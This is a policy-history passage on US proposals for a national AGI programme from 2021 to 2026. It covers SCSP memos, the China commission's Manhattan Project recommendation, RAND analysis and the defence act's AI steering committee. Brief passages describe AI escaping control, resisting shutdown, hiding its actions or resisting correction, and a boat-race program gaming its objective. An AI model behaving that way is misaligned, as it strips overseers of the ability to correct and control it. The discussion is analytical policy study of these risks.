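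In exchange, SCSP gave up the Commission's role as an adviser to Congress, and nobody in government had to read its work. A private foundation may publish non-partisan analysis, but it generally pays a penalty tax if it lobbies for particular bills. This may help explain why SCSP has written strategies and memos where the Commission wrote draft legislation. SCSP still had little trouble getting officials' attention. Four days after it released its first big report, Jake Sullivan gave his speech on chips as the keynote at its summit (Boston Global Forum, 2022).

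### General AI in the reports of 2022 to 2024

That first report came out on 12 September 2022, eleven weeks before ChatGPT. SCSP was already impressed by foundation models. Its *The Technologies That Will Drive Future American Competitiveness* includes a "ghost chapter" of three language models' answers to questions about the contest with China. It also includes a failed forecast by an Anthropic model, trained on data from 2021, which rated a Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as unlikely.

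That chapter does not mention AGI and treats AI as one of several general-purpose technologies. SCSP's *A Competitiveness Agenda* proposed regulating AI by its uses, with separate rules for each sector, mostly from existing agencies, and the closest attention to uses that could do the most harm. Under that approach, health regulators would oversee a hospital's diagnostic software, but no one would be responsible for a powerful general model before somebody put it to use.

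SCSP was enthusiastic about national "moonshots" before it became interested in AGI. Its *A Contested Future* listed the lack of a modern moonshot among the reasons for America's weaknesses. SCSP's examples in 2022 included putting fusion power on the grid by 2028 and providing internet access from a constellation of satellites. For AI, it suggested systems that could explain their decisions when a user asked.

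In the same report, SCSP borrowed the phrase "the most important century" from Holden Karnofsky, then one of the leaders of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had used it mainly to describe the possibility that advanced AI would transform the world within decades, perhaps disastrously. SCSP applied it to emerging technologies in general and left out most of his argument about AI.

On the day the report appeared, a journalist asked Schmidt whether people might lose control of AI. According to the transcript of the Project for Media and National Security's *AI and National Security Report* (2022), he was more worried about biological weapons, followed by cyberattacks and misinformation. He said loss of control would become relevant only when a system could choose its own objective, which many people expected "within a couple of decades". Robert Work added that the American military was staying well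 away from systems that could choose their own goals.

Their condition is too strict. The program in OpenAI's boat race never chose its own goal but still behaved in a way its designers did not want. A much more capable system could cause serious trouble for the same reason, even if people had set all its objectives.

ChatGPT changed what SCSP wrote about. SCSP set up a task force for *Generative AI*, published in September 2023, under Andrew Moore, the former commissioner behind the "AI stack", and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. The staff used ChatGPT, Bard and Claude to summarise research and test their arguments. They wrote that AGI was coming "into view" and cited a Microsoft paper that had found "sparks" of it in GPT-4.

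The 2023 report was also SCSP's most cautious. It compared the state of the world with the years before the First World War, and made avoiding a destabilising AI arms race one of its two main objectives. It called for countries to agree on rules for AI weapons, with enforceable penalties. It still ranked people ahead of computing power and data as the most important ingredient of AI leadership. But it also warned against "irrational fears" and against trying to eliminate every risk.

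By May 2024 SCSP's emphasis had moved toward winning. It modelled its *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024) on NSC-68, the secret 1950 paper that set out America's Cold War strategy. Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, later wrote that the purpose of NSC-68 was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of top government into a decision. A document written in that style is better evidence of what SCSP wanted than of how likely its predictions were to come true.

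A section called "The Road to AGI" predicted agents that would remember what they had done, use tools and carry out plans. SCSP thought that larger models, trained on several kinds of data and on experience of the real world, could then lead to general ability in virtually all tasks. It did not expect a single breakthrough. In a footnote, it warned that agents from different makers might interact in unstable ways, with possibly catastrophic results. In the main text, however, it insisted that discussion of AGI should not focus mainly on risks, because America's rivals were trying to reach AGI first. It cited the Manhattan Project and the space race as examples of what the country could do when it mobilised.

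### The memo of January 2025

SCSP had planned for 2025 since its first report, which called that year an opportunity to start "the next phase" under a new or re-elected president. In January 2025, it published *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a six-page memo in a series for the incoming president. The web version is titled *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*. Two months earlier, a congressional advisory commission on China had also proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI.

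SCSP wrote in a memo that "the next level of AGI" was expected that year, which is a smaller claim than it seems. The memo takes its levels from a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, which classed ChatGPT as "emerging" AGI, the lowest level. The next level, "competent", requires a system to match at least the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. SCSP agreed that "virtuoso" AGI, two levels above "competent", had not arrived. Yet by the summer SCSP's own magazine was describing ChatGPT as "narrow AI", so readers of both publications could reasonably wonder how close SCSP thought AGI was.

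In the memo, SCSP argued that the United States should act urgently because China was better organised. China had two institutes in Beijing devoted to general AI, more than three million 5G base stations and about twice America's electricity generation. The United States had better chips and nearly nine times as much private investment in AI, but no national programme with AGI in its name. SCSP's evidence of greater Chinese ambition is thin. Two research institutes are far less than a crash programme, and the national plan that SCSP cited set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, which is not the same as building AGI.

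SCSP's proposals came under three headings.

**Organisation.** SCSP proposed that the government run several moonshots at once, so that one failure would not end the whole effort. The most concrete was a "Washington D.C. AGI System", a large computing cluster on a military base near the capital. The president's AI adviser would oversee it and a general would lead it, as in Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme to develop and deliver Covid-19 vaccines. SCSP expected a base to provide quick permits, military engineers and easy access for government users. For the first six months, a steering committee modelled on the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, which had brought scientists into the work on radar and the atomic bomb, would report directly to the president. A small team of strategists under the vice president would plan for the longer term.

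A new fund would pay for the moonshots and for civilian agencies' use of AI. An infrastructure bank would offer cheap loans, loan guarantees and investment for large AGI projects, to attract private capital.

Under SCSP's plan, the National Security Council would prepare options for the president to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that an enemy had turned against the United States. The government would expand its work against the spread of chemical and biological weapons to cover AGI, tighten export controls and require strong cybersecurity from developers. SCSP left some questions for the new administration to settle, such as how to limit harm from open models and how much control the government should take over AGI development.

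SCSP called the moonshots affordable because AGI was not purely a matter of hardware, but it gave no cost for any of them. At around $30,000 each, the 100,000 chips in a cluster like xAI's in Memphis would cost about $3 billion, excluding buildings and electricity, and SCSP wanted several programmes. Its proposal to use military land was less novel, because Biden ordered the Pentagon and the Energy Department that same month to find sites that private companies could lease for AI data centres. But SCSP wanted a general to run the project for the government's own purposes.

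The memo compares the two countries' power supplies but contains no energy proposals. It refers readers instead to a separate 2024 plan, in which SCSP backed fusion, space-based solar power and long-duration storage. None of these was likely to supply much electricity before the 2030s, but SCSP expected the next level of AGI within months.

In 2025 SCSP paid more attention to the immediate problem of supplying data centres with electricity. Abigail Kukura, who directed its work on future technologies, told AI Today that "energy is the first bottleneck we're coming to". A single data centre could need between one and five gigawatts, and one gigawatt is enough for a city of about 750,000 people. Kukura complained that developers could wait three or four years for permission to start building, and that a transmission line could take ten years. In April Schmidt told a House committee that American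 data centres would need another 29 gigawatts by 2027 and 67 more by 2030. SCSP still supported fusion, and in October a commission it had convened asked for a one-time federal investment of $10 billion in the technology.

### What SCSP kept and what it changed

The five questions from the start of this history bring out the differences between the Commission's work and the memo:

| Question | The Commission, 2021 | SCSP's memo, January 2025 |
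|---|---|---|
| What do officials fear? | China leads in AI and spreads its digital platforms | China reaches AGI first, or an enemy uses AGI as a weapon |
| Which lever do they prefer? | Talent, adoption and research funding | National AGI programmes, a government cluster and loans for infrastructure |
| Which actors matter? | The president, Congress and the departments | The president, a White House adviser, a general and the leading companies |
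| How far off is general AI? | "Decades away" in the January draft | The next level within a year |
| Can AI itself be the danger? | Yes, in a brief passage that calls for alignment research | Only in an enemy's hands |

The memo's oldest themes are China and White House leadership. Its strategists under the vice president are a smaller version of the Commission's Technology Competitiveness Council. The commissioners had also appealed to great national efforts of the past, invoking the interstate highways, but in 2019 they had said specifically that AI was *not* like the Manhattan Project.

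SCSP's use of the comparison therefore reflects a different theory of how a country wins. The Commission had thought that every serious competitor could get the technology, so it concentrated on applying it well. On SCSP's theory, a few organisations can build something decisive before anyone else, so a government should make sure they have chips and electricity. The rising cost of training had made this theory more plausible by 2025. But SCSP also reported in the memo that DeepSeek's V3 appeared to outperform OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was less than a year old. This is evidence against the theory, because a lead that lasts for months is a poor basis for the century of dominance that SCSP promised.

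The memo discusses talent as a point of comparison with China, partly in a footnote, but makes no proposals about it. SCSP was still interested in talent, which had its own section in the 2024 strategy, but no longer treated people as the main route to leadership in AI.

SCSP asked for less than the Commission on the danger from AI itself, since the Commission had at least called for alignment research. SCSP's memo treated AGI as close enough to justify a wartime style of organisation but proposed no work on keeping it under control. It mentions "safe and controllable" AGI only when describing one of the Chinese institutes. Expecting AGI sooner should have made alignment research more urgent.

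### Schmidt's case against an AGI race

In March 2025 Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argued against the kind of project SCSP had just recommended.

Their argument starts from the possibility that AI will automate AI research. The first country to do so might improve its systems so quickly that it could disarm its rivals, or it might lose control of the systems. Either outcome would threaten every other country. A rival that expected such a project would have good reason to stop it by spying, hacking the training run or, in the last resort, bombing the data centre. The three authors called the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They thought it could keep the peace if each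 side understood that a bid for sole control would fail.

SCSP's cluster looks much riskier on this view. A huge computing centre on a military base, under a general and with the stated aim of American domination, would be easy to find and unlikely to be mistaken for a commercial project. Schmidt and the others preferred to deter bids for domination, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and compete in chips, drones and the economy.

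The theory also has weaknesses. Satellites can detect a data centre but not a better algorithm, so a government might learn too late that a rival was close to domination, or attack over a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence rests on a fairly clear line, the use of a weapon, but no one has defined the point at which ordinary AI development becomes a bid for domination. A country that drew that line too low could start the war it was trying to prevent.

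The paper and the memo agree on much, including export controls, protection of model weights and the need for a way to disable a rival's system. But SCSP wanted the option of attacking AGI that an enemy had already turned into a weapon, while Schmidt and his two co-authors expected countries to attack earlier and accepted that American data centres could be targets.

SCSP did not change its position to match its chairman's. In the summer of 2025 its magazine was still arguing for a national AGI programme, and Maykish considered the case for one even stronger than the case for going to the moon had been. Schmidt's own forecasts were inconsistent. At an SCSP event in April he described a "San Francisco consensus" that AGI would arrive within three to five years, joking that he called it that because everyone who believed it lived in San Francisco.

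In August he and Selina Xu, a technology analyst in his office, published an essay in *The New York Times* urging Silicon Valley to be less fixated on AGI. They wrote that no one knew how soon AGI would come, that China was already using existing AI in factories, farms and public services, and that Americans who thought only about AGI could fall behind in using the AI they already had. Their argument was close to the Commission's original case for adoption.

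Schmidt could, without contradiction, think AGI likely within five years, oppose a race to monopolise it and want hospitals to use today's models. But the three positions lead to different budgets, and the January memo directed the money to the race.

### Criticism of SCSP's funding and influence

Critics had questioned Schmidt's financial interests before SCSP took up AGI. In October 2022 CNBC reported that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the Commission. CNBC found no sign that Schmidt had broken any rules, and his spokesman said he had complied with all of them. In December Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Pentagon how it handled conflicts of interest on its advisory boards.

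The same concern applies to SCSP, which is not subject to the disclosure rules that bound the Commission. SCSP has described itself as "privately funded" but "publicly minded", and points to its bipartisan board. That is a good answer to anyone who suspects it of working for one party, but it doesn't address the possibility that experts from both parties are advancing an agenda that suits their funder.

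Schmidt was also an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models SCSP used for its "ghost chapter" in 2022, months before the public could try them. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because SCSP also used an OpenAI model and a freely available one, and printed the Anthropic model's mistake about Ukraine. But it does illustrate how close SCSP was to the companies it wrote about. Leading AI developers also helped inform the 2023 report, in which SCSP advised the government on how to regulate them.

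Schmidt's investments are nonetheless a poor guide to which policy he will support. An investor in AI could profit from public loans for data centres but lose from a government takeover, and the January memo ruled out neither.

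## Proposals to Congress for a national AGI programme, 2024–2025

By the time SCSP addressed its January 2025 memo to an incoming president, Congress had been receiving advice about AGI for almost a year. The first advice was about restraining the companies trying to build AGI, but by November 2024 one of Congress's own advisory bodies was urging it to fund a race to AGI.

### Three documents of early 2024

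In autumn 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the State Department hired a small company called Gladstone AI for about $250,000 to study the security risks of advanced AI. Gladstone published its report, *Defense in Depth*, in March 2024, after talking to more than 200 people in government and industry. The company warned that AI could become a weapon of mass destruction, that people could lose control of AGI, and that human extinction was a possible result.

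Gladstone wanted Congress to create a new agency to license the training of powerful models, and to make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of compute. It also suggested outlawing the publication of such models' weights. Biden's order of the previous October had only required companies to report what they were doing. The State Department had paid for the study, which carried a disclaimer that its views were not the government's.

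On 15 May 2024 four senators, the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, published a roadmap for AI legislation. They had held nine forums with more than 150 participants. They asked for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research, which had been the Commission's target. On AGI, they noted that people disagreed about what the term meant and how to tell when AGI had arrived. They encouraged the relevant committees to define AGI with experts' help and estimate its likelihood and risks before developing a policy. They set no deadline for this work.

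Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was much surer of the answers. In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that he published in June 2024, he argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He estimated that spending on computers multiplied the compute behind the best models by 10^0.5, or about three, every year, and that better algorithms had an equal effect. Together they give

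10^0.5 × 10^0.5 = 10

times as much effective compute each year, or 10,000 times as much in four years. Aschenbrenner expected a jump in ability like the one from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to GPT-4. After that, he thought, AI systems could do AI research themselves and might fit a decade of progress into a year.

He concluded that no start-up could safely handle the result. He predicted that the government would take charge of a national AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and compared it to the Manhattan Project. SCSP had made the same comparison a month earlier, but he supplied a detailed argument for it. He had also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, which gave him a financial interest in persuading others that AGI was close.

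### The China commission's recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, reports every year on how trade with China affects American security. Party leaders in the House and Senate choose its twelve members. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, sent on 19 November 2024, made 32 recommendations and put a national AGI programme first on its list of the ten most important. All twelve members voted for the report as a whole.

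In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The two parts of this definition conflict, so it doesn't establish when the programme would have achieved its goal. A system that equalled a competent person at everything would satisfy the first part, while the second describes what researchers usually call superintelligence.

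The recommendation included two specific powers:

- *Contracts.* Congress would give the executive branch broad authority, and money, to sign contracts lasting several years with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Agencies normally depend on yearly appropriations, which makes it hard to promise a company that the government will still be paying when a data centre opens.
- *Priority.* Congress would direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX" rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". Under the Defense Production Act, suppliers must fill orders with an ordinary defence rating before commercial ones, and DX orders before both. Suppose a factory has orders for electrical transformers from a hospital, an army base and an AGI data centre. If it could not deliver them all on time, the data centre would come first.

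The China commission did not name a budget, a site or a director, and Reuters reported that it offered no specific investment strategies (Martina and Tong, 2024). Michael Kuiken, the member who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies, just as the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had used contractors. He said the commission had left the details to the executive branch.

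The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had very thin evidence that China was racing toward AGI. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter containing its recommendation, describes large Chinese investments in chips, data centres and military AI, including a plan to increase China's total computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025. But it puts the United States ahead in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. It cites industry insiders who thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI, and the chairman of Alibaba, who said two years. Some analysts thought that two Chinese models had roughly matched GPT-4 by mid-2024. Neither the investments nor the models' performance is evidence of a Chinese government programme to build AGI.

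Jacob Helberg, another member and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely replied that the report mentioned AGI only where it recommended that America pursue it. Lovely compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in nuclear missiles that turned out not to exist. He also found technical mistakes in the report, including references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3". The mistakes suggest that few AI specialists had checked the text, though they don't disprove that China is racing towards AGI.

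Kuiken's argument did not depend on such evidence, because he had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 made this more persuasive, and the company's founder had said openly that AGI was its goal. But that goal did not show that the Chinese state had an AGI programme. The possibility of surprise is also a reason to improve intelligence on Chinese AI, which would cost far less than a national AGI programme.

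### RAND's five problems

RAND had started an initiative on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023, according to RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. Its researchers asked how the government should respond if companies built AGI, which is a different question from whether the government should build it. On 25 March 2025 Jim Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented some of their work to the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee. He asked what officials would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. He divided the problems for national security into five:

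- *Wonder weapons.* AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not strike back in kind.
- *Systemic shifts.* AGI might change which kinds of military force are effective. If it became much easier to find things than to hide them, for instance, countries that relied on concealment would suffer. Mitre noted that in past military revolutions, being able to adopt a technology had mattered more than inventing it.
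- *Empowered nonexperts.* AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that takes an amateur through the steps of making a dangerous weapon. The amateur would still have to build it, but AI agents might help with some of those tasks too.
- *Artificial entities.* AGI might act on its own in the world, against its designers' intentions, and in the extreme case resist being turned off.
- *Instability.* The race itself might lead to war. A government that believed its rival was close to a wonder weapon might attack first, even if the belief was wrong.

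In 2021 the Commission had mentioned the danger of general AI in a few sentences. Four years later, before a Senate subcommittee, Mitre gave loss of control the same standing as a surprise attack. A single national programme would be a risky answer to the problems on his list because, as he stressed at a talk in June, progress on one could make another worse (NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025)). For example, a crash effort to get the first wonder weapon could provoke the kind of attack that Schmidt and his co-authors had warned about.

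*Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), the Senate Armed Services Committee's record of the hearing, shows that Mitre opposed slowing America down. Mike Rounds, who chaired the hearing and had helped write the Senate roadmap, said that competitors would overtake the country if it slowed. Mitre agreed that it should stay ahead, and said the government should understand what the companies' models can do, experiment with them, and prepare plans for emergencies such as loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. All three tasks would cost little compared with a Manhattan Project. The other two witnesses, from the AI companies Scale AI and Cohere, talked mostly about unused military data and slow procurement, problems the Commission would have recognised.

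### An exercise for the day after AGI

RAND also invited policymakers, researchers and people from industry to rehearse such emergencies. Each "Day After AGI" exercise lasts about two hours. Players act as the president's senior security advisers, and someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. Rich Girven, who described the series for RAND, counted 52 sessions on nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 or 14 players per session.

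*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

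The players struggled to judge whether to believe either claim, and wanted the government to be able to test such claims quickly. They often favoured investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed most about how much being first would matter. Players who expected a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action that would bypass normal procedures, even if it could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

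The six sessions are useful evidence of how advisers might reason and what they would want to know, but they are too few to predict what a real president's advisers would do. They are also not evidence that China has such a programme, because the scenario told the players that it did. Some of the donors Senator Cruz had complained about, including Open Philanthropy, also fund RAND's AGI work, although RAND says donors do not influence its findings.

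### The argument for an AGI Manhattan Project

The case for a national programme holds only if AGI is near, the first country to have it would gain a decisive lead, the government can speed up the work, and people can control the result.

Aschenbrenner used trends to make the best-known argument that AGI was near. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, asked why policymakers were acting as though it were. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published that month, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. But the question was about methods rather than dates, and companies were already adding new methods. AI has also improved so quickly since then that the objection that AGI is not near is now the weakest of the four. Timing also matters less for planning than it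 seems. The Federation of American Scientists recorded that participants in the AGI forum at the Capitol in September 2025 thought the risks would grow as systems became more capable and autonomous, without any single milestone.

Supporters of a programme expected a *decisive lead* because AGI might improve itself or produce a wonder weapon. The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), arguing that even AGI could not give a country a reliable way to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once. Nobody could test such an attack in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from networks. A country with AGI therefore could not safely invade a nuclear power. This is a strong argument about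 conquest, but it does not rule out a large economic advantage or damaging cyberattacks short of war.

Whether the government could speed up AGI depends on what is holding companies back. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money, and no private company was trying to build an atomic bomb. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners stood beside Trump to announce plans to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Public money would add little unless the sums were enormous. The government could help more with permits, electricity and protection from spies, all of which it can provide without running the project itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights without government help.

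At a three-hour workshop, six professional forecasters and five experts estimated a 34 percent chance, with a range of 11 to 61 percent, that a government-led American project would be the first to build an AI that makes AI research ten times faster (*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*).

The sharpest dispute was over whether AGI could be controlled. The day after the China commission published its recommendation, Max Tegmark, a physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, called an AGI race "a suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024). He reasoned that a system better than people at all kinds of thinking would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly. He argued that nobody knew how to predict such a system or give it reliable goals, and that competitors in a race would not stop to find out, so the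 AI would win. Tegmark wanted the country to build powerful tools for science, medicine and defence instead.

Tegmark exaggerated the agreement among experts, many of whom think control is difficult but possible. He also accused the China commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI could almost certainly be controlled, but its recommendation did not discuss control at all, which is a serious omission in a plan to build something smarter than everyone. When Axios asked about the danger, Kuiken said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government, and that the risks would have to be confronted along the way. That is a good reason to prefer an American AGI, but only if someone can control it.

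Supporters argue more persuasively that a single project could be safer than several companies racing each other, because it could stop for tests without losing to a domestic competitor. It would still face pressure from abroad, especially if its stated purpose was to race. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that competition is already making companies cut corners on safety. Sarah Kreps argues there that the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, so faster and more open development could make war less likely. A secret military programme would speed up development but would not make it more open.

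The claims about timing and control are also in tension, as they were in SCSP's memo, and the China commission did not request funding for alignment research either.

### What Congress and the White House did

Congress did not create the programme or pass Gladstone's licensing system. Axios reported that most members were busy with the budget in February 2025, when Kuiken was promoting the programme. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress took the much smaller step of ordering the Pentagon to form a committee to consider AGI.

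The Trump administration adopted the Manhattan Project comparison but did not start a government project to build AGI. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to begin the Genesis Mission, which would connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to AI systems. He described it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but its purpose was to speed up scientific research. The administration left AGI development to private companies and tried to help them with faster permits and federal land. Helberg, who had told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI, joined the State Department that year as under secretary for economic affairs.

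## Frontier and general AI in the annual defence acts, 2018–2026

Congress's order to form an AGI committee was one of nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence act for fiscal 2026, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold's *The NDAA* (2026). Kraus's *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026) notes that most of the AI legislation Congress has passed since ChatGPT appeared has been in these annual acts. The acts are therefore a fairly good yearly record of what Congress thought AI security was. They lean toward measures that few members strongly opposed, because negotiators often drop a disputed provision to save the rest of the bill. In 2025, for instance, they dropped an attempt to override state AI laws.

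### Fiscal 2019 to 2023

Congress passed the fiscal 2019 act in August 2018 and dealt with AI mainly in two sections. Section 1051 created the Commission. In section 238, Congress told the Pentagon to put a senior official in charge of coordinating its AI projects and moving the results into use. That section also contains the five-part definition of AI that Congress still used in the fiscal 2026 act.

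The fiscal 2020 act contained arguably the first provision on generative AI. Congress was worried about one use of the technology, forged video and audio, and ordered an intelligence report on deepfakes and a prize competition for software to detect them.

The fiscal 2021 act was the Commission's greatest legislative success and included 19 of its recommendations. The commissioners had wanted the head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to report to the secretary of defense. Congress chose the deputy secretary instead, and let the centre award up to $75 million in contracts a year. It also authorised grants for chip factories, but did not fund them until 2022. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, part of the same law, set up a White House office to coordinate research and required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Congress also permitted the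 Pentagon to form a steering committee of senior officials on emerging technology, which the Commission had proposed and which resembles the committee of 2026. The case for these measures did not depend on how soon general AI might arrive.

Congress enacted the Commission's recommendations more slowly after the final report. In the fiscal 2022 act, it told the Pentagon to report which recommendations the department intended to carry out. This kept the recommendations under consideration, but Congress did not create the proposed digital academy or civilian reserve.

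Biden signed the fiscal 2023 act on 23 December 2022, too soon after ChatGPT's release for Congress to have written anything about it. Most of the act's AI provisions dealt with management, such as requiring civilian agencies to list their uses of AI. But Congress also ordered an assessment of risks that could kill a large part of humanity in the next 30 years, including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and emerging technologies. It gave the task to the Department of Homeland Security, which handles disaster relief, rather than to the Pentagon. RAND carried out the assessment in 2024 and included AI among the risks.

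### The first provisions on generative models

Congress first addressed foundation models in the fiscal 2024 act, which Biden signed in December 2023. It ordered the Pentagon to create a "bug bounty" that pays outsiders to find flaws in the "foundational" models the Pentagon was starting to use. It also ordered a prize competition for tools that detect or watermark the output of generative AI.

Congress's definition of a foundational model resembled the one in Biden's executive order, issued two months earlier, but left out the order's test for dangerous abilities. Congress dealt only with models the Pentagon was using and treated them as software that might have bugs.

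It went a little further in the fiscal 2025 act. ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks AI law, lists two relevant sections:

- *Section 6504* established an AI Security Center within the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency had already opened the centre in 2023, and the act gave it a basis in law. The centre writes guidance on "counter-AI" techniques, the methods an enemy might use to fool, corrupt or steal from an AI system.
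- *Section 225* told a council of Pentagon officials to assess AI models for national security risks and to develop strategies against adversaries' unauthorised access to them.

In the same act, Congress declared that AI must not undermine human decisions about the use of nuclear weapons, a position close to the pledge the Commission had proposed. Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on the principle in November 2024, the month before Biden signed the act.

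### Senator Rounds's bill and section 1535

On 31 July 2025 Mike Rounds, who had chaired the Senate hearing on AGI in March, introduced a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Pentagon. House and Senate negotiators included a version of the proposal, with the committee renamed, in the compromise defence bill they released on 7 December (DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*). Trump signed the act on 18 December.

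The bill is U.S. Congress' *S. 2604* (2025), and the enacted text appears in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). They compare as follows:

| Clause | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | Systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" | None |
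| Chairs | Deputy secretary of defense and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The same |
| Other members | The armed services' second-ranking officers, four under secretaries, the Pentagon's AI chief, and others the secretary chooses | The same |
| Forecasting | Technologies that would support AGI, such as agents and new chip designs | Much the same list, over several time horizons |
| Adversaries | Their progress toward AGI, and ways to counter it | Their use of AI in general, including AGI, and ways to counter it |
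| Military effects | Applications and implications of AGI | Effects of advanced AI on military networks and future commanders |
| Adoption | A strategy with guardrails and goals, and possibly loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments | A "risk-informed" strategy with guardrails, goals and human override, and no special financing |
| Policy for future systems | None | A policy to evaluate, adopt and govern systems more advanced than any that exist |
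| Meetings | No minimum | At least every three months |
| Deadline to form | 1 April 2026 | The same |
| Report to Congress | 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part made public | The same |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027 | The same |

The committee's remit grew, although its new name suggests that Congress weakened the bill. Under Rounds's definition, officials could have spent months arguing about whether a system counted. They now have to prepare for anything more advanced than existing AI, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. The wording has a practical flaw, because models improve so quickly that a system more advanced than any available in December 2025 could be in ordinary use before the report is due. The act also mentions AGI several times without defining it, so Congress will find it hard to judge whether the committee has answered its questions about AGI.

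Congress also shifted the emphasis from acquiring AGI to governing it. Rounds had asked about loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments, the sort of financing a government-backed AGI programme would need. Congress removed these and asked instead how people could override AI "through technical, policy, or other operational controls". This is probably the closest any of the defence acts has come to addressing loss of control. But Congress treated override mainly as a question about commanders' authority, and asked for guardrails to preserve human decisions only "to the extent practical". It did not ask the committee to consider systems that hide what they are doing or resist correction, or to propose alignment research.

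### Whether the committee has met

There is no public sign that the Pentagon formed the committee by 1 April 2026 or has formed it since. Basumallik and colleagues found no public record of its creation or a first meeting by 30 June, and none appears to have emerged by early December. The committee may exist anyway, because Congress did not require the Pentagon to announce it.

On 3 March Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth to request a staff briefing within 60 days. In the letter, which his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), he proposed six areas for the committee to study, including how well the Pentagon could detect secret Chinese data centres and how China might sabotage American AI development. He also wanted to know whether AI could become so good at AI research that progress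 would speed up rapidly and give one country a lasting lead.

These questions are much more specific than the act's, and some might have seemed like science fiction to a reader in 2021. All six areas concern China, however. Banks asked how China might interfere with American systems, but not whether those systems might escape American control.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief and a member of the committee by law, testified to a House subcommittee on 14 May, after Banks's 60 days had run out. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) described targeting software, drones, data platforms and GenAI.mil, but did not mention the committee or AGI. Its closest reference to frontier AI was a plan for national computing centres of at least 100 megawatts, where the Pentagon could train very large models on classified data. The hearing was about the year's science and technology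 plans, so the omission is weak evidence about the committee, but it suggests that AGI was not among the topics the Pentagon most wanted to discuss with Congress.

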